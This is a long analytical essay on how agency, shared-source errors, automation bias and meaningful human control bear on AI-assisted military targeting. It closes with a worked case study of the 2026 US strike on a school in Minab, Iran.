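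In the table, integrators would have a lot of agency but rather little authority. They may decide whether a label comes with its score, whether the platform keeps a log and whether anyone can switch a model off. If an organisation buys a finished language model, its integrators can't rebuild the core, but they can make smaller adjustments and add checks. Müller and colleagues point out that powerful users can override these choices, or dismiss an integrator who works as an outside consultant. Users can also bypass safeguards they find tiresome by turning to a publicly available version of the model. The authors worry that integrators low in the hierarchy may keep quiet about problems for such reasons. But integrators have some bargaining power, because an organisation can't install the system properly without them.

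The article argues from historical and hypothetical examples, and it concerns decisions to start a war, not targeting. Some of the difficulties it describes are less severe in a targeting cell. Decisions to start a war are rare, and nobody can discover what would have happened if a country had not gone to war. A cell makes many similar decisions, so an integrator has more chances to compare the tool's output with what later turns out to be true. The integrator's position between developers and users is probably much the same in both settings, but showing that would require studies of targeting cells.

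A map could be extended upstream indefinitely, because the strike also depended on the company that supplied electricity to the headquarters and on the teachers who taught the analyst to read. A reasonable limit is to include people whose choices affected what the cell's tools and rules treat as a target, as evidence or as sufficient certainty. This would include the labeller and the person who set the threshold, but not the electricity company. Researchers may still disagree about whether to include the person who chose the colour of the boxes on the screen.

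### Whether the whole cell is an agent

Blomberg reports that Hutchins attributed perception, memory, error detection and even confirmation bias to the navigation team as a whole, and denied that this language was merely metaphorical. Pfaff illustrates the idea with the philosopher John Searle's story of a man in a room who follows a rule book to produce suitable answers to questions in Chinese, without understanding a word. Searle used the story to argue that manipulating symbols is not understanding. Hutchins responded that the room, with the man and the rule book in it, knows Chinese even though the man doesn't.

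The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina reached a similar view from studying physics experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. According to Pfaff, she observed that no single person or group there produced the knowledge, and she treated the experiment itself as the producer.

Ronald Giere and Barton Moffatt accept that a system can produce knowledge but deny that it knows anything. Their example is a person multiplying two three-digit numbers on paper, which most people can't do in their heads. The person and the paper produce the answer together, but only the person knows it. Someone who reads the answer in a reliable report can know it too, without having helped produce it. According to Blomberg, Giere applied the same reasoning to Hutchins's ship and located knowledge of the ship's position in the plotter's head, not on the chart.

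Pfaff finds this attractive but thinks it leaves a difficulty for AI tools. The man in the room at least knows how his rule book works. In a cell with a complex model, perhaps no one could explain how the model arrived at a recommendation. A commander might believe the recommendation, and it might even be correct, but it's unclear what would justify the belief. Giere and Moffatt could reply that people often rely on instruments they don't understand, provided somebody has tested them properly. This reply works better when a tool identifies a tank, which a person can check against the image, than when it predicts what an enemy will do.

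Blomberg doubts that Hutchins can show that the whole team is a cognitive system just by looking at how information flows. The telephone line between the sighting positions and the chart carried only a few words and numbers at a time, so a boundary drawn where little information crosses could split the navigation team. He also raises the objection that the members' behaviour and the messages between them may already explain everything the team does, in which case treating the team as a further agent would explain nothing more.

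Blomberg tentatively suggests that the idea of a system's agency would be intelligible if the system worked with representations that play a role in its behaviour but that no member has as his or her own. The *Palau*'s routine offers few obvious examples, because somebody spoke, wrote or read each bearing at every stage. Such representations are common in a targeting cell with a tool network. When a classifier sends a score of 0.87 directly to a ranking tool, for example, the score affects the outcome even though nobody sees it or holds it as a belief. By this test, the cell has a better claim to be an agent than the navigation team had. This goes beyond Blomberg's own argument, which was about people with conventional instruments, and a critic could still explain the cell's behaviour by describing each tool and person in turn.

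The claim, even if true, would imply nothing about accountability. Courts can hold an organisation liable because the law recognises it as a legal person, without first asking whether its databases contain scores that nobody has read.

Researchers also disagree about whether anyone can measure agency. Bode places human-machine interactions on a spectrum from more room for human agency to more room for machine agency. A tool that only gathers and displays data would presumably leave more to people than one that recommends a course of action. Bode takes part of her definition of agency from a 2001 work by the anthropologist Laura Ahearn. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, quote the same work for its view that it is unhelpful to speak of "more" or "less" agency. They see agency as something people attribute to one another and to machines, rather than a property that a person or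 model has. Two users of the same chatbot may reasonably differ about whether it is an agent.

The mapping procedure does not need a spectrum of agency. The 88 per cent figure refers to hidden vehicles, so it would be wrong to report that the ranking tool had 88 per cent of the agency in the cell. A researcher must accept that both people and tools change what the next participant has to work with, that observation or records can reveal at least some of these changes, and that only people and institutions have authority. The researcher can leave open whether a model has goals or whether the cell as a whole knows where the enemy is.

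Timaite and Castelle also make a political objection that is harder to dismiss. If companies persuade the public that their models are agents, people may blame the models and overlook the companies that made them. They see a related weakness in Bruno Latour's actor-network theory, in which anything that makes a difference counts as an actor, because they think it fails to deal with power and accountability. The table's definition of agency is close to Latour's, so the objection also applies to it.

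A separate column for authority is a partial remedy. The ranking tool's entry is "None", so the researcher has to look for the person who controls its settings. The remedy works only if the written account is equally careful. "The system nominated the vehicle" leaves out everyone who took part. A better account would be that the tool ranked the vehicle first, an intelligence officer had lowered the threshold in March, and the analyst forwarded the file without opening the image.

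## How shared errors and human approval affect the decision

An analyst who forwards a file without opening the image may think the image is unnecessary because three tools agree. Their agreement is strong evidence if the tools tend to make mistakes in different cases, but if all three use the same out-of-date record, they may repeat the same mistake. A *shared-source error* is one that several tools or reviewers repeat because they rely on the same data or model.

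### How much agreement between tools is worth

Suppose three tools each classify buildings as military or civilian, and each is wrong about 5 per cent of them. If the errors are independent, so that a mistake by one tool makes a mistake by another no more likely, the chance that all three are wrong about the same building is:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125 per cent

If three tools are each wrong for 5 per cent of buildings and their errors are independent, all three are wrong together for one building in 8,000. If they all use the same register, which is out of date for 2 per cent of buildings, and a stale entry always causes an error in all three, each tool might still be wrong 5 per cent of the time, with 2 points coming from the register and 3 from its own faults. But all three would then be wrong together about 2 per cent of the time, 160 times as often as with independent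 errors.

| | Independent errors | Shared register |
|---|---|---|
| Each tool is wrong | 5% | 5% |
| All three are wrong | 0.0125% | 2.0% |
| All three are right | 85.7% | 89.3% |
| Chance that a unanimous answer is wrong | About 1 in 6,900 | About 1 in 46 |

Testing each tool separately would not reveal the difference, because the top row is the same in both columns. The tools that share a register also agree more often, in about 91 per cent of cases rather than 86, so a manager who took agreement as a sign of quality would prefer the more dangerous arrangement.

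Adding a fourth tool that uses the register hardly helps, because however many such tools the cell buys, they will all be wrong together at least 2 per cent of the time. A single check that doesn't use the register helps far more. If an analyst looks at a recent image of each building and is wrong 5 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, the tools and the analyst will all be wrong together in only 0.1 per cent of cases. An analyst who instead looks the building up in the register will repeat its mistakes.

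A map of the cell can help find these errors before they cause harm. The researcher traces each tool's inputs back and looks for shared sources, just as the checks in Hutchins's cockpit all relied on the weight on the fuel panel. A shared source may lie outside the cell. For example, two classifiers from different companies may have learned from images that the same person labelled, but a map that starts with the finished classifiers will show them as separate sources.

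### Whether different language models make different mistakes

Buying language models from different companies may not provide independent opinions, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, from 71 models, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would have produced 33 per cent. In another set, from 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

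Random choice is a low baseline for shared errors, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and two unconnected people might both choose them. But whatever the reason for a shared error, a cell that wants a second opinion needs to know whether that opinion will repeat the first mistake.

Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An investigator who went by product names would have counted these models as two separate sources, perhaps mistakenly.

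Taking a majority vote among models doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent and at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. Some of this shortfall may come from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones, but the result is still poor for a method that people often use to make answers more reliable.

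AI models also tend to share errors in forecasting, which is closer to a commander's work than a law exam is. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, based on earlier research.

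A cell might do better by choosing models that differ more deeply. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to measure such differences among 38 models by compressing their writing. Compressing two texts together saves more space when they share patterns. Pairs of models whose texts had fewer patterns in common also shared fewer wrong answers on ten separate tests, after adjustments for the models' ability and for tempting wrong options. The relation was weak, with an average rank correlation of about −0.22, and even the most dissimilar fifth of pairs shared more wrong answers than chance would predict. Pairs whose texts differed more in meaning shared just as many errors as other pairs. Two briefings that read differently may therefore contain the same mistake.

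These findings also count against using one language model to review another. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, each model overrated the less accurate ones because it accepted wrong answers that it had also given. None of these studies tested image classifiers or military intelligence, where the overlap in errors could be larger or smaller. To measure that overlap, a cell would have to find out the correct answers for past cases and count how often its tools were wrong on the same ones.

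### Following the machine against the evidence

An error from a shared source can mislead even a careful analyst, because nothing on the screen contradicts it. In automation bias, by contrast, the person has contrary evidence available. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) include in automation bias cases where the person could retrieve the evidence but has not looked at it, as when an analyst leaves an image unopened.

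Medical experiments provide some of the clearest measurements, because the researchers know the right answers. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct grade about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct grade 20 per cent of the time, moderately experienced ones 25 per cent and very experienced ones 46 per cent. Some of the drop may have come from harder images, since each radiologist saw the right and wrong suggestions on different mammograms.

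A trial with a separate control group found a smaller effect. In the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to judge AI output critically. Half could consult language-model advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and the other half could consult advice without those errors. The doctors with the flawed advice scored 73 per cent and the others 85 per cent. All the doctors were free to ignore the advice, and the training evidently did not fully protect those given the flawed version.

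*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports the large experiment closest to military work. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, then offered them advice and let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public, so the results may not apply to trained operators, but they are a reason to avoid very short training courses.

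An operator can also have personal reasons to agree with a system. Amoroso and colleagues cite the argument that someone who overrules a system and turns out to be wrong will take the blame personally, whereas someone who follows it can blame the system. Superiors can add to the pressure to agree. In reports from Gaza, which the Israeli military disputes in part, an anonymous source said that staff felt judged by how many targets they produced, and another described checks of about 20 seconds per name. An officer who approves quickly under those conditions may not particularly trust the system, in which case better training would do little and changing how performance is judged might help more.

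### When people ignore good advice

The opposite failure also happens. Copenhagen's emergency medical service tested a machine-learning model that analyzed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, and published the results in *JAMA Network Open* in 2021. Between September 2018 and December 2019, the model flagged 5,242 calls. The researchers randomly divided these calls into two groups and alerted dispatchers to the calls in only one group.

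| | Alert shown | No alert shown |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Not recognised | 22 | 32 |

The difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. Yet across all calls, the model recognised 85 per cent of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers without alerts recognised 77.5 per cent. The clearest sign that dispatchers did not use the model's advice is the 22 cases in the first column, where the model correctly flagged the call and the dispatcher still did not recognise the arrest.

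The dispatchers may have had good reason to be sceptical, because fewer than one in five alerts turned out to be a cardiac arrest. They also recognised about nine in ten of the flagged cases unaided, so the alerts could add little. The trial can't rule out a modest benefit, but it shows that a tool can outperform people in a direct comparison and still make little difference when they receive its advice.

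*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews research on both failures. It reports that people may reject an accurate system after seeing it fail once, and that detailed explanations can backfire because busy users with more to read are more inclined to accept the answer. A cell that tries to correct one failure may therefore cause the other. For example, if a commander punishes every uncritical approval, staff may start rejecting good recommendations to show they are paying attention.

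### Measuring how much the person changed

When people sometimes copy a tool and sometimes ignore it, an investigator may want to measure how much they contribute. Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a measure of causal responsibility in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. It uses *entropy*, which expresses in bits how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and the toss of a coin with two heads has none.

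For a tool that recommends one of two actions and a person who makes the final choice, the formula is:

human responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Y is the tool's recommendation and Z is the action that follows. H(Z) is the total uncertainty about the action, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows the recommendation. The person scores 0 if the recommendation always determines the action, and 1 if the action is independent of the recommendation.

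Suppose a tool recommends "strike" and "don't strike" equally often, and an officer follows each recommendation 90 per cent of the time. The two actions are then also equally common, so H(Z) is one bit and the score is:

−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47

An officer who follows the tool 99 per cent of the time scores about 0.08, while one who rejects one recommendation in ten scores 0.47, almost half the maximum. A score of 0.47 does not mean that the officer made 47 per cent of the decisions.

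Douer and Meyer's calculations suggest that a person contributes little when the tool is much better at the task. If the tool is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, the score falls below 0.2, assuming both weigh the possible mistakes in the same way. The score is the same whether the officer must approve each strike or can only veto it, as long as the officer makes the same choices. But the model leaves out time, and in a real cell an officer with five seconds to veto a strike may well choose differently from one whose approval the weapon has to wait for.

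Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the measure on 60 students at Tel Aviv University. The students acted as factory inspectors and judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective, aided by a tool that classified the item with a red or green light. Each student used two tools: a weaker one that was right about 69 per cent of the time and a stronger one that was right about 87 per cent. For half the students, the rectangles were so hard to tell apart that their own ability only matched the weaker tool's, while the others could match the stronger one. (One formula in the paper subtracts H(X) where it should subtract H(Y), evidently a misprint.)

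After using each tool, the students rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7. The "ideal" column gives the score of a perfectly rational person who knows exactly how good the tool is.

| Student's ability | Tool | Ideal score | Measured score | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weaker | 0.69 | 0.77 | 4.3 |
| Low | Stronger | 0.12 | 0.46 | 2.5 |
| High | Weaker | 0.87 | 0.85 | 4.9 |
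| High | Stronger | 0.47 | 0.60 | 3.9 |

How responsible the students felt broadly matched their measured contribution, but it seems to have depended more on how good they thought the tool was. In a second experiment, 30 students of low ability used two strong tools, one of which classified items as defective on the slightest evidence. With that tool, their measured contribution was higher (0.85, compared with 0.43 for the other), and they also felt more responsible. People apparently take over more of the decision when a tool's priorities differ from their own, even if the tool is better than they are at the task.

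The second row of the table is the most useful for judging the measure. Students of low ability with the stronger tool had a responsibility score nearly four times the ideal because they overrated their own judgement. They distinguished good items from bad less well than the tool did alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light.

A simple calculation shows the same weakness. Suppose the tool is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and two officers each reject 10 recommendations. The first checks carefully and rejects exactly the 10 wrong ones. The second picks 10 at random, on average rejecting one wrong recommendation and nine correct ones. The first officer makes no mistakes and the second makes an average of 18, compared with 10 for someone who always obeys. Yet both officers score 0.47 if their rejections are spread evenly between the two kinds of recommendation.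 An officer who does the opposite of every recommendation scores 0, like one who always obeys, because in both cases anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the action.

A low score can mislead as well. A commander who examines every file carefully and finds that a good tool is right 99 times in 100 gets the same 0.08 as one who approves almost everything unread. Douer and Meyer's more general formula also treats all of the automation's input as known. A person who overrules the tool after looking at the same image could then score close to zero, if the image was enough to predict that person's decision. Using information that the tool lacks raises the score, but reading the same information better than the tool does adds little to it.

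Douer and Meyer's score describes a person's average contribution over many decisions. They do not claim that it measures judgement, and they acknowledge that it does not assess responsibility for a single past event. A manager could still use the score to spot an approval step that changes almost nothing. To find out whether that step is useless or the tool is very good, the manager would have to compare the approvals and rejections with what later turned out to be true.

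### What meaningful human control requires

Campaigners and governments want human approval to amount to *meaningful human control*. The term has no agreed definition, but it broadly means that people can understand and check what a system proposes, and can change or stop the action, under their actual working conditions. The campaign group Article 36 was already distinguishing meaningful from perfunctory control in the debate about autonomous weapons in 2013. Amoroso and colleagues extend the requirement to decision-support systems. They say a decision-maker must be able to check whether the system's findings are true, form a considered view of its recommendations, judge the likely effects of acting on them, and filter out bad advice.

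Human approval is meant to ensure that someone can catch the machine's failures, be held to account, and act as a moral agent where lives are at stake. Holding a person to account is dangerous if they can't catch failures. An officer who must answer for the result but cannot prevent a mistake mainly shields others from blame.

The Pentagon's position is that people decide. Its 2023 directive requires weapons with full or partial autonomy to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not specify which levels are appropriate, and it does not cover software that only recommends targets.

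In September 2026, witnesses before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, challenged this reliance on human approval. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times. She said that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, said that small changes in the input can substantially change the output of statistical AI systems, and that it may be hard to reconstruct how they reached a recommendation.

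Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, warned against blaming AI for everything, since it can also help staff verify intelligence and notice changes in images. He wanted the Pentagon to collect data on whether AI-assisted strikes had hit their intended targets. Amnesty International's Amanda Klasing proposed that the Pentagon state in its annual reports on civilian casualties whether AI was involved, which the law does not specifically require. Without such data, both the Pentagon's confidence in human judgement and the witnesses' doubts can be based on little more than individual cases, such as the strike on a school in Minab.

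The experiments and the testimony suggest that a reviewer needs at least four things, one of which is time. The analyst in the invented cell had 90 seconds for each of 40 vehicles. If a proper check takes six minutes, the analyst can check only ten in an hour, and the cell must shorten the list, add analysts or admit that 30 vehicles go unchecked. A faster tool may not give the reviewer more time. Amoroso and colleagues discuss AI that would detect nuclear missiles, which can arrive less than half an hour after launch. Faster detection should give leaders longer to think, but people would have to verify the warning because a false alarm could start a war, and verifying it could use up the time saved.

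The reviewer also needs evidence that doesn't come from the tool or its sources. The commission opened its hearing with an example from 2004, when an American squad leader in Kirkuk, Nick Ellison, saw two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. An alert reading "armed men, firing" would have been accurate but would have left out what mattered. Seeing for oneself isn't always enough, though. The F-15 pilots flew past two Black Hawks and mistook them for Iraqi helicopters. Independent evidence makes the person and the tool less likely to make the same mistake, but the person may still make a different one.

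Competence means knowing both the subject and how the tool tends to fail. The very experienced radiologists knew their subject, but they still followed the wrong suggestion or made another error on more than half of the images where the tool was wrong. Amoroso and colleagues call for training in "reflective skepticism" as well as in operating the system. They also warn of *selective adherence*, in which people accept advice only when it confirms what they already believe. An analyst who suspects a neighbourhood may carefully question every label that clears a house there but accept every label that condemns one. Practice on cases with known answers, including some with wrong recommendations, would at least show analysts which mistakes they tend to miss.

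Finally, the reviewer needs to be able to refuse in practice. An officer may have the formal right to reject any target but know that three rejections in a shift will bring a call from a superior. Staff may hardly ever reject anything because they are afraid to, or because the tool is accurate. An inspector could find out which by slipping known errors into an exercise and seeing who objects.

Even a reviewer with all four may approve a mistake in the rules themselves. Mysyshyn told the commission that AI would not correct a system built on the assumption that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target. Feldstein made a similar point about commanders who decide in advance how much civilian harm is acceptable. If a tool marks every man of a certain age in a district as a fighter, and the reviewer's instructions contain the same definition, the reviewer will reach the same result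 however long they spend on the file. This is also a shared-source error, and only someone with authority over the definition can correct it.

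## The Minab school strike as a worked case

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, US Tomahawk missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The strike was apparently a shared-source error caused by an old entry in a US database, which still listed the building as military although it had been a school for years. According to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg News investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, no other American targeting error this century has killed as many children.

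### What is public so far

The Pentagon began a full investigation in March but had apparently not published its report by 4 December 2026. On 22 November 72news.ru (2026), drawing on The Atlantic, reported that officials had still not given the cause of the strike. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reported that an officer from outside Central Command, which carried out the attack, had submitted findings to the command in April. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described a plan to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would give the Pentagon 30 days after completing the investigation to send the report to the armed services committee, but the 30 days can't start while the Pentagon calls the investigation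 ongoing.

Almost everything known about the causes therefore comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. Most of the detail comes from Bloomberg and CNN, and many other articles repeat one or the other. For example, The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats Bloomberg, and Straight Arrow News repeats CNN. As a result, a detail that appears in ten articles may have come from one official.

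Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182, and counts of the children among them from 120 to 168. The highest figures come from Iranian state media, which reported 168 children and 14 adults. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) quotes Minab's prosecutor, who gave a total of 156, including 120 pupils, though the categories in his breakdown add up to 155. Amnesty International also gives 156 dead and 120 children. Shalev reports an independent count of 157, including 123 children. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), which matched some names on lists of the dead with details on body bags and caskets. Some of the disagreement may come from careless copying, because OHCHR's *UN High Commisisoner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026) gives 168, the state media figure for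 children alone, as the total for pupils, teachers and others.

### How the building stayed on the list

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy inside one compound. Accounts differ on when they were separated. Brumfiel (2026) dates the wall to between 2013 and 2016, The Washington Post (2026) says the school had been walled off since 2015, and Gizmodo cites an NBC report that the separation happened about 15 years ago. The Los Angeles Times reports that the walls and entrances were finished by 2017, and describes a 2018 image that shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. Whichever date is right, these signs of a school had been visible from above for about eight years before the strike. Just Security points out that the school had also been online for years.

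In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and logged remarks about them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the main military intelligence database, which supplies the information for targeting. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees it, plans to replace it with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), a platform that uses AI. The Decoder reports that the replacement is years behind schedule and that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB.

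Later accounts have made the analyst's note sound more definite than it may have been. Officials told Bloomberg about remarks on modifications. In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that the analyst had raised concerns about whether the building was part of a base. According to The Decoder's headline, the analyst had noted that the site was a school. Nobody has published the note, and if it mentioned only a new wall and entrance, a colleague reading it would still have had to work out what those changes meant.

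Staff reviewed the building several times without changing its entry. Kaine writes that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a legitimate target after the analyst raised concerns. Old images explain only part of this. The New York Times, as cited by The Decoder, reported that the imagery was seven years old, so it dated from about 2019, when the walls and play markings were already there. If the images were as sharp as the commercial ones, they gave the reviewers reason to doubt the label. The reviewers may not have looked closely, or may have trusted the label more than the images.

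The targeting system contained warnings that some of its Iranian records were out of date. CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved strikes, and two of them gave "expediency" as the reason. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, according to Aydogan (2026), who summarises the CNN report. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first. This was sensible up to a point, because missile launchers can move, but the use of a fixed building can also change, for example if it becomes a school.

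Commanders can also ask for *target vetting*, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but that it is unclear whether anyone started vetting.

The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If rechecking one target took half an hour, which is a guess, 1,000 would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 analysts. At that rate, rechecking might have delayed the war by days rather than months. Finding the analysts could have been harder. Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, said that targeting had withered as a career over two decades and that by 2017 he could barely find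 people for the work. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

The Minab entry went into the Maven Smart System with the other candidates and was among the recommended targets for the first day. Officials said Maven had cut the time needed to prepare such lists from hours to minutes. They also said some Central Command staff had expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why.

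Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Hegseth had dismantled most of these teams, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. According to the officials, a decision was also made not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews were customary but not required.

Central Command officers then created the coordinates from DIA data. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that the agency's "target coding" labelled the school building itself as a military target. The missiles hit between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m., during lessons. The Associated Press (2026) found that munitions struck at least five buildings in the compound, and reports that about ten minutes before the strike, pupils were waiting for their parents to collect them.

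The table arranges these steps as described earlier for a targeting cell. The last column is partly inferred from the usual duties of each position, since the public accounts do not identify who held the positions.

| Who or what held the information | In what form | Where it should have gone | What stopped it | Who could have prevented the strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and public websites, by 2018 | Walls, a separate entrance and a playground | The analysts who maintain the target record | Nobody corrected the record | Those analysts, by changing the label |
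| An intelligence analyst, in 2019 | Remarks in a separate digital tool | The MIDB | The tool had no link to the database | The analyst or a supervisor, by pressing for a correction, if they had the means |
| Staff who reviewed the target | A military label and, reportedly, images from about 2019 | The MIDB, as a correction | They left the entry unchanged | The reviewers, by marking the target as doubtful |
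| The target-development system | Warnings that records needed rechecking | Senior commanders | The warnings reportedly arrived, but commanders set them aside | The commanders, by waiting or by dropping unchecked targets |
| Maven | The military label, among many other data | Central Command staff, with a warning about its age | Staff reportedly relied on the software to raise any problem | The staff who prepared the list, by checking the record themselves |
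| The civilian-harm team | Nothing yet, though its work includes mapping civilians near a target | The planners and the approving commander | Nobody involved the team | Senior commanders, by asking for a review |
| Central Command's final list | Coordinates for the school building | The launch crew | Nothing | The approving commander, by refusing, or a legal adviser, by objecting |

The wrong label reached the launch crew, but the evidence against it stopped much earlier. A broken-links analysis might have found years before the war that the analyst's tool was not connected to the database. It would have helped less with the wrong label, because every link that carried the label worked.

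### Testing the explanations

Officials, journalists and critics have offered five main explanations. Each fits some rows of the table better than others.

| Explanation | What it explains well | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Human error, not AI | Why the label was wrong years before the war | Why later checks in an AI-supported process also missed it |
| Over-reliance on AI | Why staff may have skipped a check that they thought the software did | How the label became wrong, and why commanders set warnings aside |
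| Broken databases | Why the 2019 remarks never reached the people choosing targets | Why reviewers who looked at the site again left the label unchanged |
| Command haste | Why commanders reportedly accepted old records in February 2026 | Why nobody corrected the entry in the seven years before that |
| Staffing cuts | Why no civilian-harm specialist looked at the site | Why target analysts had missed the school long before the cuts |

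Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argued less than three weeks after the attack that human error was to blame. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told him that the compound would have been a deliberate target from lists that people had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. People would have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for computer-vision software to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

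Albergotti has good evidence for where the mistake began, since the label was already wrong in 2019, long before Maven became central to the military's work. He also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because even an internet search could have found the school. This is a prediction, as nobody is known to have run such a check. His article appeared months before officials described how staff had relied on Maven, so he could not have been responding to their account.

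There is little evidence that a language model chose the school. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* says that planners can use AI tools such as Claude to generate target lists from the database. Neither article establishes that Claude suggested the school. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Central Command's priority list, so an ordinary database search for its facilities could also have found the building's entry.

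Over-reliance is a separate charge, which could hold even if AI chose nothing. In the experiments on automation bias, people followed wrong advice. In the Minab case, some staff apparently relied on the software to warn them, so they may have taken the absence of a warning to mean that the record was sound. That would be reassuring only if the software checked for the problem. Palantir said it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

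Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but added that people who use tools such as Maven often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them. After the strike, Palantir built a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and one person said it had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that the check the staff had expected was technically possible and that someone could have asked for it before the war, though it doesn't prove that Palantir should have provided it earlier.

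The Bloomberg and CNN accounts are hard to reconcile if they describe the same person. A commander who saw a warning about old records and set it aside can't also have been waiting for the software to give it. Both may be true of different people, for instance if the warnings reached senior commanders but not the staff who prepared the list. In that case, better flags in Maven might have helped the staff but would have done little for commanders who already had a warning and were in a hurry.

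Prominent supporters of the staffing explanation include a former Pentagon official, quoted by Hürriyet Daily News, who called the strike a natural result of changes the Trump administration had made. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg were less certain that a civilian-harm review would have raised questions about the site. A team that maps the civilians around a target seems more likely than most to notice a school. But Central Command's one remaining specialist could hardly have mapped the surroundings of 1,000 targets in a few days, even if the planners had asked.

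The explanations are more compatible than the headlines suggest. Human error and poorly connected databases can explain the false label, while haste, reliance on software and staff cuts can explain why it was still there in February. The officials described an accumulation of small decisions rather than one catastrophic one. The outdated record is the best-supported factor, since every detailed account includes it. AI's role is less certain, because the evidence for it is mainly what a few officials told Bloomberg about their colleagues' expectations.

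### The US government and the UN investigators

The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. Officials have repeated that the investigation continues and that the United States does not target civilians. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame. In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but doubted that any report could be conclusive. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, went further in May, saying that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

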